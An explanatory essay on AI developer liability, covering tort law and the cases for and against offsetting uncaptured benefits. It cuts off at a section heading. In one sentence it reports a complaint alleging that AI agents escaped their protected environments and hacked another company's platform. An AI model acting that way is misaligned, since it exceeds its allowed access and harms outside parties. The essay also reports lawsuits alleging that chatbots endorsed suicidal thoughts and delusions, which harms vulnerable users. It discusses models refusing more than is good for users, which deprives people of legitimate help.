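# Should AI developers' liability for harm be reduced because they cannot capture all the benefits they create?

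## What it means to set benefits against harms in liability law

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. In the United States, most of it is tort law, a largely judge-made body of rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. Companies that release general-purpose AI models do a great deal of good that nobody pays them for, as well as some harm for which victims may seek compensation. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether the unpaid good should reduce what the companies owe for the harm. The problem is older than AI, but it arises on a larger scale with these models.

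Suppose a developer offers a model that teaches programming, free or for a small fee, and millions of people learn from it. One of them, who could not code before, uses the lessons to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and finds it highly implausible that the developer should owe the stranger anything merely because the release made the theft possible. Other scholars favor stricter rules, some of which would make the developer pay.

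Uncaptured benefit is any gain from a product that does not reach its producer as revenue. Part of it goes to customers as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond the price they pay. A learner who would have paid $300 for the lessons but paid $20 has a surplus of $280. Another part is external benefit, a gain to people who have no dealings with the producer or its customers, such as everyone whose data stays safe because a former learner found a flaw in a widely used program. An external harm is a loss to such people, like the emptied wallet.

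### The argument in steps

The argument for lowering developers' liability runs as follows.

1. Under full liability, a producer pays for all the harm that its product causes.
2. The producer receives only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to customers and strangers.
3. Full liability therefore puts all of the harm on the producer's books and only some of the good.
4. The law should correct this imbalance by lowering what the producer owes.

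An offset is any legal device that follows step 4 by lowering what an injurer owes because the injurer's activity also does good.

People conclude from step 3 that full liability is unfair to the producer and that it drives worthwhile products off the market. They often treat these as one objection, but some invented figures show that the first can hold when the second doesn't. Suppose the programming tutor earns its developer $20 million a year after ordinary costs, gives everyone else $80 million of benefit, and causes $30 million of harm. Society is $70 million better off with the tutor, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses $10 million a year and will withdraw it. Now suppose the harm is only $5 million. The developer keeps $15 million and stays in business, so the objection about lost products doesn't apply. The fairness objection is as strong as before, because the developer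 still pays for all the harm and still receives a fifth of the benefit.

The two conclusions also call for different evidence. Data on profits, prices and market exits can help show whether liability suppresses useful products. Such data cannot settle whether liability is unfair, because that depends on what an injurer owes the person it has hurt.

The figures above leave out the fact that a developer can often make its product safer. If $6 million of extra safeguards would cut the harm from $30 million to $10 million, a fully liable developer will buy them and end the year $4 million ahead. If an offset has eliminated the developer's liability, it has no financial reason to buy them, even though they would prevent $20 million of harm. An offset that keeps a good product on sale can therefore also leave it more dangerous than necessary.

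Each step can be challenged. In practice, few companies meet the rule in step 1, because some victims never find out who hurt them and some injurers run out of money. Step 2 is true of almost every seller. A bakery does not collect the full value of its bread either, and few people think its liability should be reduced when it poisons someone, so a defender of the argument has to show that the gap is unusually large for AI or matters more there. The move from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest. A government could also correct the imbalance by leaving the producer's liability unchanged and subsidizing the benefit, as the economist Steven Shavell has argued.

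### The gun seller

Debates over AI liability have used the gun seller as a test case. A person who kills a dozen people with a gun can almost never compensate the families. The killer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages and so not fully deterred by them. One economic response is to make the shop or the manufacturer pay. The shop can then raise its prices, require buyers to carry insurance, turn away risky customers or spend more on locks. This applies the economist Ronald Coase's idea that where people can bargain easily, whoever bears a liability first can pass the cost along by contract. For AI, the developer takes the place of the shop. If a user can do far more damage than they can pay for, liability has to fall on a company with deep reserves to have much effect. If the likely harms are small, users can pay for them and have the best chance of avoiding them.

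The objection is that guns also prevent crimes. A robber may avoid a store whose clerk could be armed, and an armed bystander sometimes stops an attack. Nobody pays the gun shop for preventing these crimes, so if it must pay for the shootings and gets no credit for the prevented crimes, a gun will cost more than its overall effect on society warrants. This is the four-step argument applied to guns instead of AI models, and it holds only to the extent that the claimed benefits are real.

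Someone who favors making the shop pay can accept that such benefits may exist but deny that they should reduce the shop's liability. A government that values these benefits can estimate their size and reward the people who produce them. For example, it could pay a bystander who stops a shooting, which would give the bystander a more direct incentive than lowering the shop's liability would. This also avoids the problem of the judgment-proof defendant, because the government is the one paying.

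The defender of the shop can reply that nobody can count the murders that did not take place, that a bounty for rescues invites people to stage them, and that voters who fear guns will never fund such a scheme. If officials price only the effects they can measure, and the unmeasured effects are larger and point the other way, the result may be worse than pricing nothing. The same worry applies to AI. If chatbots swing an election, it is hard to say whether the change was good or bad, let alone what it was worth. But much of the benefit of AI comes as new consumer products, whose value economists have some ways to estimate.

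A benefit that is too hard to measure to support a subsidy is also too hard to measure to support a precise discount on damages. It may still support a cruder rule, like one that American courts already use. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan cites, courts have traditionally regarded selling cars and firearms as socially acceptable. When a retailer is accused of screening customers carelessly, judges therefore review the policy implications of the claim before letting a jury decide it. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers hold valid licenses.

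### Fault, care and activity

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. A company that blasts rock pays for a neighbor's cracked wall no matter how well it planned the blast. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a driver who was attentive and sober owes nothing to a pedestrian who ran into the road.

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, who stated it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In symbols, an injurer is negligent for omitting a precaution if

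B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss which the precaution would remove. Suppose that a filter for the programming tutor costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million theft from 5% to 1%. It prevents 4% of $50 million, or $2 million a year in expected harm, which is more than it costs. A developer that leaves it out is negligent.

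Even with the filter in place, a 1% chance of theft remains, which comes to $500,000 a year in expected losses. This is residual harm, meaning harm that remains despite reasonable care. The victims bear it under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

Economists distinguish between two choices that these rules influence. The care level is how much an actor spends on making a given activity safer, for example by buying the filter. The activity level is whether, and how much, an actor engages in the activity at all, which here means whether to release the tutor and how many people get access. In principle, either rule gives the developer a reason to buy the filter, but only strict liability makes it count the residual harm when it decides how widely to release the tutor. Supporters of strict liability see this as a merit, since they think a product should cover its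 own costs. The argument from uncaptured benefit is also strongest here, because a developer that pays for all of the residual harm but captures only part of the benefit may release too little.

Benefits can enter the Learned Hand test as well. If the filter also blocks honest students, the lessons they lose are part of its burden, even though that loss never appears in the developer's accounts. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because courts applying it can consider such benefits to others.

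### Customers and strangers

People who use a model can bargain with its developer over safety to some extent, because they can compare products, read the terms, pay more for a safer service or go without. They also receive the consumer surplus that makes the risk worth taking. The owner of the wallet never chose the tutor, got no lessons from it and had no chance to ask for a filter. Setting the gains of millions of learners against the owner's loss would therefore mean weighing benefits to one group against harm to someone outside it.

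The line is less clear in practice, because some customers, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, bargain badly. The same events can also produce both kinds of claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that a case in California state court centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while a case in federal court concerns its role in his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause the federal case for the state one. Both cases include claims of negligence and strict liability, although only Adams was a stranger to the product. Her estate's suit was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025).

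### Where an offset can enter

Lawmakers and judges can credit a producer for uncaptured benefit at four points. Which point they choose determines who bears the cost.

- They can choose fault over strict liability. A careful developer then owes nothing, and the victims of residual harm go without compensation from it. Courts can go further and count benefits to others in deciding what reasonable care requires.
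- They can reduce damages. The owner of the wallet would win the case and collect, say, 60% of the loss.
- They can grant immunity, a legal rule that bars a claim that would otherwise succeed. The victim then collects nothing, even from a careless developer, unless legislators pair the immunity with a no-fault fund, a scheme that compensates injured people without proof of fault and draws its money from a tax or levy.
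- They can pay the producer outside liability law, through a subsidy, a prize or a tax credit. This is not strictly an offset, because the developer still owes the victim in full. It answers the same complaint, and taxpayers bear the cost.

### US law for AI developers in late 2026

American law does not now impose full liability on AI developers. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to them, since it governs every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. Developers who take reasonable care therefore already do not have to pay for the harm that still occurs. Even a careless developer may escape some claims, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that a consumer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent may have no remedy against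 anyone. The argument for an offset is thus mostly an argument against proposals for stricter rules. Such proposals are common, and scholars who would replace negligence appear to outnumber those who defend it.

The most likely route to stricter liability is products liability, under which sellers are liable for harm caused by defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It applies only if a model counts as a product rather than a service, and no state court has clearly resolved that question for software. The most discussed ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's role-playing chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward.

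Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided in *Garcia*. Bosman, Park and Robinson, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, emphasize the court's distinction between defects in the app and ideas expressed within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) likewise describes a court treating a chatbot as a consumer product to the extent that the claims arose from its design. An article on the legal site Mondaq says the case left the product question open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case will not resolve that question.

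Products liability would miss some harms because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform. Nobody had sold that company anything, so negligence would be its more natural claim. Legislators have filled a few gaps. California now bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

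Plaintiffs filed the first large batch of injury suits in 2025 and 2026, most of them against OpenAI. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and seven more suits followed on one day that November. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

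These cases have multiplied faster than they have progressed. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits as of December 1. Mondaq's article reports that the court in the Raine case had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the death.

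Governments have sued as well. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety while selling a harmful product. Texas then brought its own case under consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their suit seeks to change the companies' conduct, so it does not involve deciding how much to pay a victim.

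Suits by strangers raise that question most directly. Families of people killed or hurt in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's conversations to the authorities and that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow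 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

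## The case for a fault standard that counts benefits to others

Under a negligence rule, people who take reasonable care owe nothing for harm they cause anyway. Defenders of the rule justify this partly by the benefits that risky activities bring to everyone. American judges were already making that argument about steam-powered machines in the nineteenth century.

In the 1873 New York case *Losee v. Buchanan*, a steam boiler exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's property. A jury found a paper company negligent and cleared two other defendants. Losee argued that negligence did not matter, because throwing a boiler onto someone's land is a trespass however it happens.

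Earl, who wrote the court's opinion, disagreed. He reasoned that society needs factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads, so an owner who runs them properly is not responsible for accidental damage to a neighbor's property. In his view, the neighbor is already compensated by "the general good, in which he shares," and by the right to put the same things on his own land. Earl also declined to follow *Fletcher v. Rylands*, an English case in which the owners of a reservoir had to pay for flooding a mine even though they had not been careless.

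Earl's two forms of compensation differ in kind. The general good is an external benefit. The right to run one's own boiler is a matter of reciprocity, since neighbors who impose similar risks on each other come out roughly even. A defender of AI developers can use the first idea more easily than the second, because someone whose cryptocurrency wallet has been emptied may benefit from better software but is unlikely ever to release a frontier model.

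Earl did not treat usefulness as a complete excuse. He approved of an earlier ruling that made a canal company pay, without proof of carelessness, when its blasting threw rocks at a house, even though canals were on his list of things that civilization needs. He distinguished that case from the boiler case because flying rock was the direct and necessary result of blasting, while the boiler exploded by accident.

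### Hylton's model

Hylton's *Duty in Tort Law* (2006) offers an economic model that accommodates both of Earl's ideas. He begins with a problem in the standard theory, which recommends strict liability where reasonable care cannot remove the danger. Care never removes all danger, so the theory would support strict liability for nearly everything, including driving. It also cannot explain why someone who keeps a lion in the backyard is strictly liable while some courts judge zoos by negligence.

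Hylton's answer is that the right rule depends on how an activity's external benefits compare with its external harms. The model runs as follows.

1. Injurers take reasonable care under either rule, so the rules differ only in their effect on the activity level.
2. As an activity grows, each extra unit brings the actor less benefit and costs the actor more. Call these the marginal private benefit (MPB) and the marginal private cost (MPC).
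3. Each unit also gives outsiders a benefit b and leaves them with residual harm h. The best scale for society is where MPB + b = MPC + h.
4. Under negligence, a careful actor pays for none of the harm and collects none of the external benefit. It stops where MPB = MPC, which is the best scale for society if b equals h.
5. Under strict liability, the actor pays for the harm and still collects none of the external benefit. It stops where MPB = MPC + h, which is the best scale only if b is zero.

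An example with invented figures shows how large each rule's error can be. Suppose a careful developer gains $20 from the first user of its programming tutor, and the gain from an additional user falls by $1 for every million people who join. Each user causes $6 of residual harm to strangers.

| External benefit per user | Best scale for society | Scale under negligence | Scale under strict liability |
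|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15 million users | 20 million | 14 million |
| $6 | 20 million users | 20 million | 14 million |
| $10 | 24 million users | 20 million | 14 million |

When the external benefit is $1, strict liability misses the best scale by 1 million users and negligence misses it by 5 million. When the benefit is $10, both rules give too few people access, strict liability by 10 million and negligence by 4 million. With linear figures like these, strict liability comes closer to the best scale only if the external benefit is less than half of the external harm. Hylton states a looser rule, favoring strict liability when external harms substantially outweigh external benefits and negligence when the two are roughly equal.

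This explains the difference between the lion and the zoo. Even in a steel cage, a backyard lion exposes the neighbors to a risk that far outweighs the novelty of seeing it up close. A zoo also exposes people to risk, but it gives the public substantial benefits in return.

Reciprocity has a similar effect in the model. Suppose two firms each impose $1 of harm a month on the other. Under strict liability, each would pay the other $1, and their activity levels would stay the same. If the firms merged, the new company would have no reason to pass that dollar back and forth between its divisions. In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) therefore bases the choice of rule on how far people exchange similar risks and how far benefits reach outsiders.

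When external benefits greatly exceed external harms, Hylton thinks courts may reasonably go beyond negligence and relieve the actor of any duty of care. This works as a subsidy, because the actor saves the cost of precautions, but it can reduce the total gain to society. In the $10 row of the table, suppose that reasonable care costs $3 per user and that harm doubles to $12 without it. A developer with no duty drops the precautions and expands to 23 million users, close to the ideal of 24 million. But because harm per user doubles, the total gain to society falls from $280 million to about $219 million, which is less than the $238 million that strict liability would produce. A no-duty rule makes more sense where precautions would prevent little harm.

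### Which benefits courts count

Hylton's model gives every dollar of external benefit the same weight, wherever it comes from. But in *The Domain of Torts* (2017), Stein argues, based on his reading of the cases, that courts weigh costs against benefits only when the risky activity benefits the public. If the benefit is purely private, he says, they ask instead whether the injurer exposed the victim to a risk beyond those that people ordinarily impose on each other.

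Stein gives the example of a father, Arnold, who sets up an inflatable bouncy house for his daughter's birthday. It takes off and lands on the porch of a neighbor, Victoria, causing $2,000 of damage. Such accidents happen about once in a hundred cases, so the expected harm was $20, far less than the party was worth to Arnold's family. A court that only minimized total costs could find him not liable. Stein holds that a court would disregard the enjoyment, because Arnold's side keeps all of it, and would consider whether inflatables are common in the neighborhood. If they are, Victoria bears the loss; otherwise, Arnold owes her $2,000.

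A court would treat a railroad differently because the public gains from it as well as its owners. It would apply the Learned Hand test and excuse the company if further precautions would have cost more than they saved. The company can make a profit and still qualify, because Stein counts a benefit as public when society at large gains along with the injurer.

If Stein is right, AI developers have a good claim to cost-benefit treatment for some uses of their models and a weak one for others. A model that helps diagnose rare diseases resembles the railroad, and one that writes jokes for a birthday card resembles the bouncy house. The same general-purpose model does both, so a court would have to decide whether to classify the whole model or only the use that led to the injury. It would also have to decide how to treat consumer surplus, which goes to people other than the producer, but perhaps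 only to the producer's customers.

Courts impose strict liability on activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gave them six factors for identifying these activities, including the activity's value to the community. The more valuable the activity, the weaker the case for strict liability. The *Restatement (Third)* dropped this factor, and Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), notes that its drafters also expressly disavowed it. Under their replacement test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a significant risk even when everyone uses reasonable care.

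The change weakens the claim that American law openly exempts valuable activities from strict liability. The old factor may partly survive in the requirement that the activity be uncommon. The drafters wrote that there is less concern about whether an activity is acceptable once it becomes common and normal, and that useful activities are more likely to become common. They also explained the requirement by reciprocity, as when drivers impose risks on one another.

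### Ramakrishnan's argument about general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan applies Hylton's point to AI. His central objection to general strict liability is that it makes people bear all the costs of their activities even when they do not capture all the benefits. He considers AI developers an extreme case because their models are general-purpose technologies, like computers or the internet, which are especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them.

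General-purpose models also make harm harder to foresee. A company that builds self-driving software can anticipate most of the ways it might injure someone, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to consider every field in which people might use, alter or abuse it. Risks that nobody can describe are difficult to insure. Courts have been reluctant to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for defects in products that other companies build with them, partly because they doubted that the component makers could buy insurance. Ramakrishnan sees a parallel in a university that licenses a model, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may owe the patient damages, but he sees no reason to hold the original developer liable unless it had grounds to expect carelessness.

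His simplest case of misuse is the programming tutor whose student empties a stranger's wallet. He also describes a model that makes sending e-mail much more efficient and so helps a criminal spread malicious software. In both cases, honest users want the same ability that makes the harm possible, so a developer has few ways to remove the danger without also removing some of the value.

The filter from the Learned Hand example costs $1 million a year and prevents $2 million of expected theft. Suppose it also blocks honest students from lessons worth $1.5 million to society, for which the developer would have collected only $100,000. The filter's full cost to society is then $2.5 million, more than the theft it prevents, so society is better off without it. A strictly liable developer would install it anyway, because doing so costs the developer only $1.1 million and avoids $2 million in damages.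 Under negligence, a court that counts the students' loss will find that leaving out the filter was reasonable. A court that counts only the developer's own costs will wrongly find the developer negligent, so the advantage of negligence over strict liability depends on what judges and juries count.

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to single answers as well as whole products, using the example of medicine dosages. Developers can influence how freely a model discusses safe and unsafe doses of a common drug by training it on examples and writing principles for its behavior. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used such an answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for users. If it had to pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, its interests would match society's, at least if courts made no mistakes.

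Medical diagnosis raises the same problem with higher stakes. A chatbot may give a doctor or patient a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient may die as a result. Human doctors also make reasonable mistakes. Ramakrishnan expects that if developers had to pay for every such death regardless of fault, they would hold back tools that contribute a great deal to medicine.

Ramakrishnan uses these examples to answer an objection almost as old as *Losee*. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court said that a dangerous machine harms the public and ought to be suppressed if its profits will not cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan responds that a developer rarely faces a single choice between releasing a model and withdrawing it. Liability also influences which markets the developer enters and what its model will do in each of them. For instance, some consumers have mental health problems,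 so a strictly liable developer might prefer to sell to businesses even if a consumer chatbot would do just as much good. He adds that liability has probably driven some very beneficial products, such as vaccines, off the market.

The three main examples test the rule differently. The person who misuses dosage information is a user of the model, and the misdiagnosed patient is either a user or the patient of a doctor who is one. Only the wallet's owner is a complete stranger. This matters because Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, criticizes negligence on economic grounds but would keep it for injuries that arise within voluntary transactions. For harm to outsiders, he proposes that an injurer and a victim who were both careful should divide the loss according to how much each contributed to it. Ramakrishnan and Weil may therefore be closer on dosages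 and diagnosis than their general positions suggest, while their sharpest disagreement is about harm to strangers.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

Some advocates of strict liability would confine it to the worst dangers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that such a model causes, even if it acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

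Ramakrishnan argues that courts would struggle to reach this result on their own. They have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item, as opposed to using it, as an abnormally dangerous activity, and frontier models may soon be too common to qualify. A legislature could remove both obstacles, as the bill would.

He has two further objections to strict liability for especially dangerous abilities. One is that it is hard to decide which abilities qualify. A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by itself may count as abnormally dangerous. It is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code would count, or the ability to find them only in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and negligence already takes that into account. The institute's bill avoids much of this problem by attaching liability to catastrophic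 harm instead of to a list of abilities. It would also leave most claims over dosages, diagnoses and single stolen wallets to other law.

The other objection also applies to the bill. Suppose many models can already help attackers break into computer systems. Releasing another one openly might enable a few more attacks while helping defenders fix far more vulnerabilities. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm from those attacks without counting the benefit to defenders. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is an open empirical question, so this is a reason to consider the benefits of a particular release, not a general case for open models.

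### Malfunctions

Ramakrishnan accepts something close to strict liability when a model clearly malfunctions. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, one that endorses the obvious delusions of a psychotic user, and a medical assistant that invents plainly false information. In such cases he finds it plausible that the injured person should recover damages without proving exactly what the developer did wrong.

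He thinks this exception is consistent with his main argument. A flagrant malfunction is strong evidence that the developer either failed to look for a serious problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. Liability for malfunctions therefore falls mostly on developers who were probably negligent, and it should discourage few useful, carefully built products. Even a carefully built model, by contrast, will sometimes give a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

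Ramakrishnan prefers to handle these cases within negligence law. Once the plaintiff shows that the model malfunctioned, a jury could infer carelessness without expert testimony or other evidence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. He suggests that a model malfunctions when it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by outsiders.

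The reason is partly practical. Frontier labs know far more about their models than anyone else does, and many of the outside experts who could testify against them used to work for them, still own their stock or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan's other reason is moral. He is willing to deny some victims compensation so that liability doesn't deprive other people of a valuable activity, but he is much less willing to make a victim with a strong claim bear extra expense just because a longer investigation would produce information useful to the public.

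If courts defined malfunctions too broadly, the exception could apply to most of the cases the rule is meant to cover. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, shows how this might happen under products liability. Developers usually state a safety goal as something to prevent, such as a crash or harmful content. Every crash or harmful message therefore departs from what the developer intended and fits the *Restatement (Third)*'s definition of a malfunction, however good the system was. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

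Geistfeld's remedy is to ask what consumers expect. People adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of risk, so he concludes that an injury caused by AI is not necessarily a malfunction. This reasoning works better for users than for strangers, who may never see the warning. Ramakrishnan's version carries less risk of a perfection tax because it requires a clear flaw and the developer can still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

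### The size of the credit

The relief that negligence gives a careful developer does not depend on how much the product benefits outsiders. Suppose two careful developers each sell a product that leaves $500,000 of residual harm a year. One product is the programming tutor, which gives outsiders $2 million of benefit, and the other is a novelty chatbot that benefits only its paying customers. Both developers receive a $500,000 credit, which is $1.5 million too small for the tutor and $500,000 too large for the chatbot. The credit is the right size only if external benefit equals residual harm, as in the middle row of the table.

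Ramakrishnan replies that courts can adjust negligence in ways they cannot adjust strict liability. Judges can dismiss a category of claims early if exposing defendants to them would have intolerable consequences for the community. They can also send ordinary cases to a jury and ease the plaintiff's burden after a malfunction. He does not want judges to dismiss categories of claims so freely that developers face little liability, and he admits that they may strike the wrong balance.

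Such adjustments face the same problem that Ramakrishnan raises against subsidies, which is that benefits are hard to measure. The problem is smaller when a case concerns one safeguard, because judges need to estimate only the value of the uses it would block. The case for counting benefits in negligence is therefore stronger when courts are judging a particular filter than when the benefits would excuse all the remaining harm from a whole product.

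Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, disputes the premise that developers fail to capture so much of the benefit. He argues that AI developers and users together keep the benefits, as revenue, cost savings and competitive advantages, while third parties bear many of the costs. Counting users' gains as internal would remove much of the consumer surplus from the argument, because a developer that faces more liability can raise its prices, and users who value the product enough will pay. It would not remove external benefits, or the surplus of people who use a free service and would leave if they had to pay.

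### Whether courts would question a release

Hylton's model assumes that negligence does not affect activity levels, and Weil regards this as a serious defect. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver needed an SUV when a lighter car would have been less dangerous to others. Similarly, they do not ask whether the owner of a rottweiler could have been just as happy with a poodle.

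The Learned Hand formula permits such questions. Staying home is a precaution, so in theory a court could compare its burden with the harm it would prevent. But the value of a drive or a pet is largely subjective, and judges have little means of measuring it. Even Richard Posner, the formula's most prominent defender, does not expect courts to decide whether canals would be a safer substitute for railroads.

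Weil predicts that courts will be equally narrow with AI, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil has since gone further, arguing that some dangerous behavior may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. In those cases, a court could find no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

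A negligence rule can also keep an activity too small, which is a problem for those who favor it because it protects useful products. Weil borrows an example from David Gilo and a coauthor. A factory can make a $1,000 profit while causing $110 of harm, or expand and make $1,100 while causing $130. A taller smokestack would cost $120 and eliminate the harm at either scale. At the smaller scale, the smokestack costs more than the harm, so the factory can skip it and owe nothing. At the larger scale, it would need the smokestack to avoid liability, and its profit would fall to $980. It therefore stays small, and society gains $890 instead of $980. Under strict liability, the factory would expand and build the smokestack. An AI developer might likewise keep a useful model in limited release to avoid reaching the scale at which a negligence rule would require costly safeguards.

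Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger could count as too much activity, but he thinks it is more natural to call it careless development. Jury instructions do not mention the distinction between care and activity. Courts have also found defendants at fault for choosing to engage in an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

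He also attributes the driving cases to custom. Society accepts unnecessary trips, and judges defer to that custom. No similar custom allows a company to release a system that may behave dangerously on the grounds that nobody knows how to prevent it. He suggests that a developer that relied on this excuse would invite punitive damages.

Both scholars discuss *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 British case about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside her home. Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan cites this to show that courts can find an entire activity negligent. But Weil points out that Lord Reid also thought it wrong to consider the difficulty of removing the risk, and ruled for the defendants only because the danger was extremely small. The case therefore supports judging the activity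 itself but offers poor support for a standard that counts benefits.

*Lance* does not close the gap either, because a drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easy case that few frontier models will resemble. It is harder to decide whether a developer released a mostly beneficial model too early or too widely. The *Restatement (Third)* gives Weil some support on this point. Its commentary says that a court may consider wider social concerns and decide that no duty existed when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to manufacture a product.

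Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case by pointing to its safety testing before release. This choice fits his view that a jury would react badly to the first defense. It is weaker evidence of how a court would rule if the precautions were sound and the plaintiff objected only to the model's release.

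## The case for reducing damages when the same conduct also lowers risk

In a negligence case, courts consider the benefits of a risky choice when they decide whether it was careless. If they find that it was, the injurer owes the victim the whole loss, even if the choice also protected someone. Porat (2007), in *Offsetting risks*, argues that the injurer should owe less in such cases. He calls this the Offsetting Risks Principle. It goes further than the negligence rule because it would help defendants already found at fault.

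### A doctor with two treatments

Porat's main example is a doctor who must choose between two treatments that are equally useful if nothing goes wrong. Treatment A has a 10% chance of injuring the patient's left arm, a loss of 5,000. Treatment B has a 10% chance of injuring the right arm, a loss of 4,000. The expected loss is 500 with A and 400 with B, so a careful doctor would choose B. This doctor carelessly chooses A, and it injures the patient's left arm.

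Under present law the doctor owes 5,000. Porat would charge 1,000, which he reaches as follows.

1. Choosing A exposed the left arm to an expected loss of 500.
2. It also spared the right arm an expected loss of 400, which the careful treatment would have imposed.
3. The careless choice therefore added 100 of expected loss, or one-fifth of 500.
4. If the doctor pays one-fifth of the injury, a 10% chance of paying 1,000 comes to 100, which is exactly the risk that the mistake added.

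Present law instead gives the doctor a 10% chance of paying 5,000. That is 500 in expected liability, five times the added risk.

Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, imagines a doctor who makes the same mistake with 100 patients. With the figures above, about ten patients would lose 5,000 each, or 50,000 in total. If all 100 had received the careful treatment, about ten mostly different patients would have lost 4,000 each, or 40,000 in total. The mistakes therefore raised the patients' total loss by 10,000.

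| Rule | Payment to each injured patient | Total for ten injured patients |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Probabilistic recovery | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| Offsetting Risks Principle | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Probabilistic recovery adjusts damages for the chance that the victim would have suffered a loss anyway. With treatment B, each injured patient would have faced a 10% chance of losing 4,000, an expected loss of 400, so damages fall from 5,000 to 4,600 per patient. Under this rule, the doctor gets credit only for the risk that the ten injured patients avoided. The other 90 patients avoided the same risk, a combined expected loss of 36,000, but they have no injury and don't sue. Under Porat's principle, the doctor gets credit for them too, which is why total damages are 10,000 instead of 46,000.

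The table also shows that injured patients pay for the credit. Each loses 5,000 and collects 1,000, largely because other patients fared better than they otherwise would have. Porat acknowledges that this looks like undercompensation and would leave the shortfall to social or private insurance.

### Why overcharging matters

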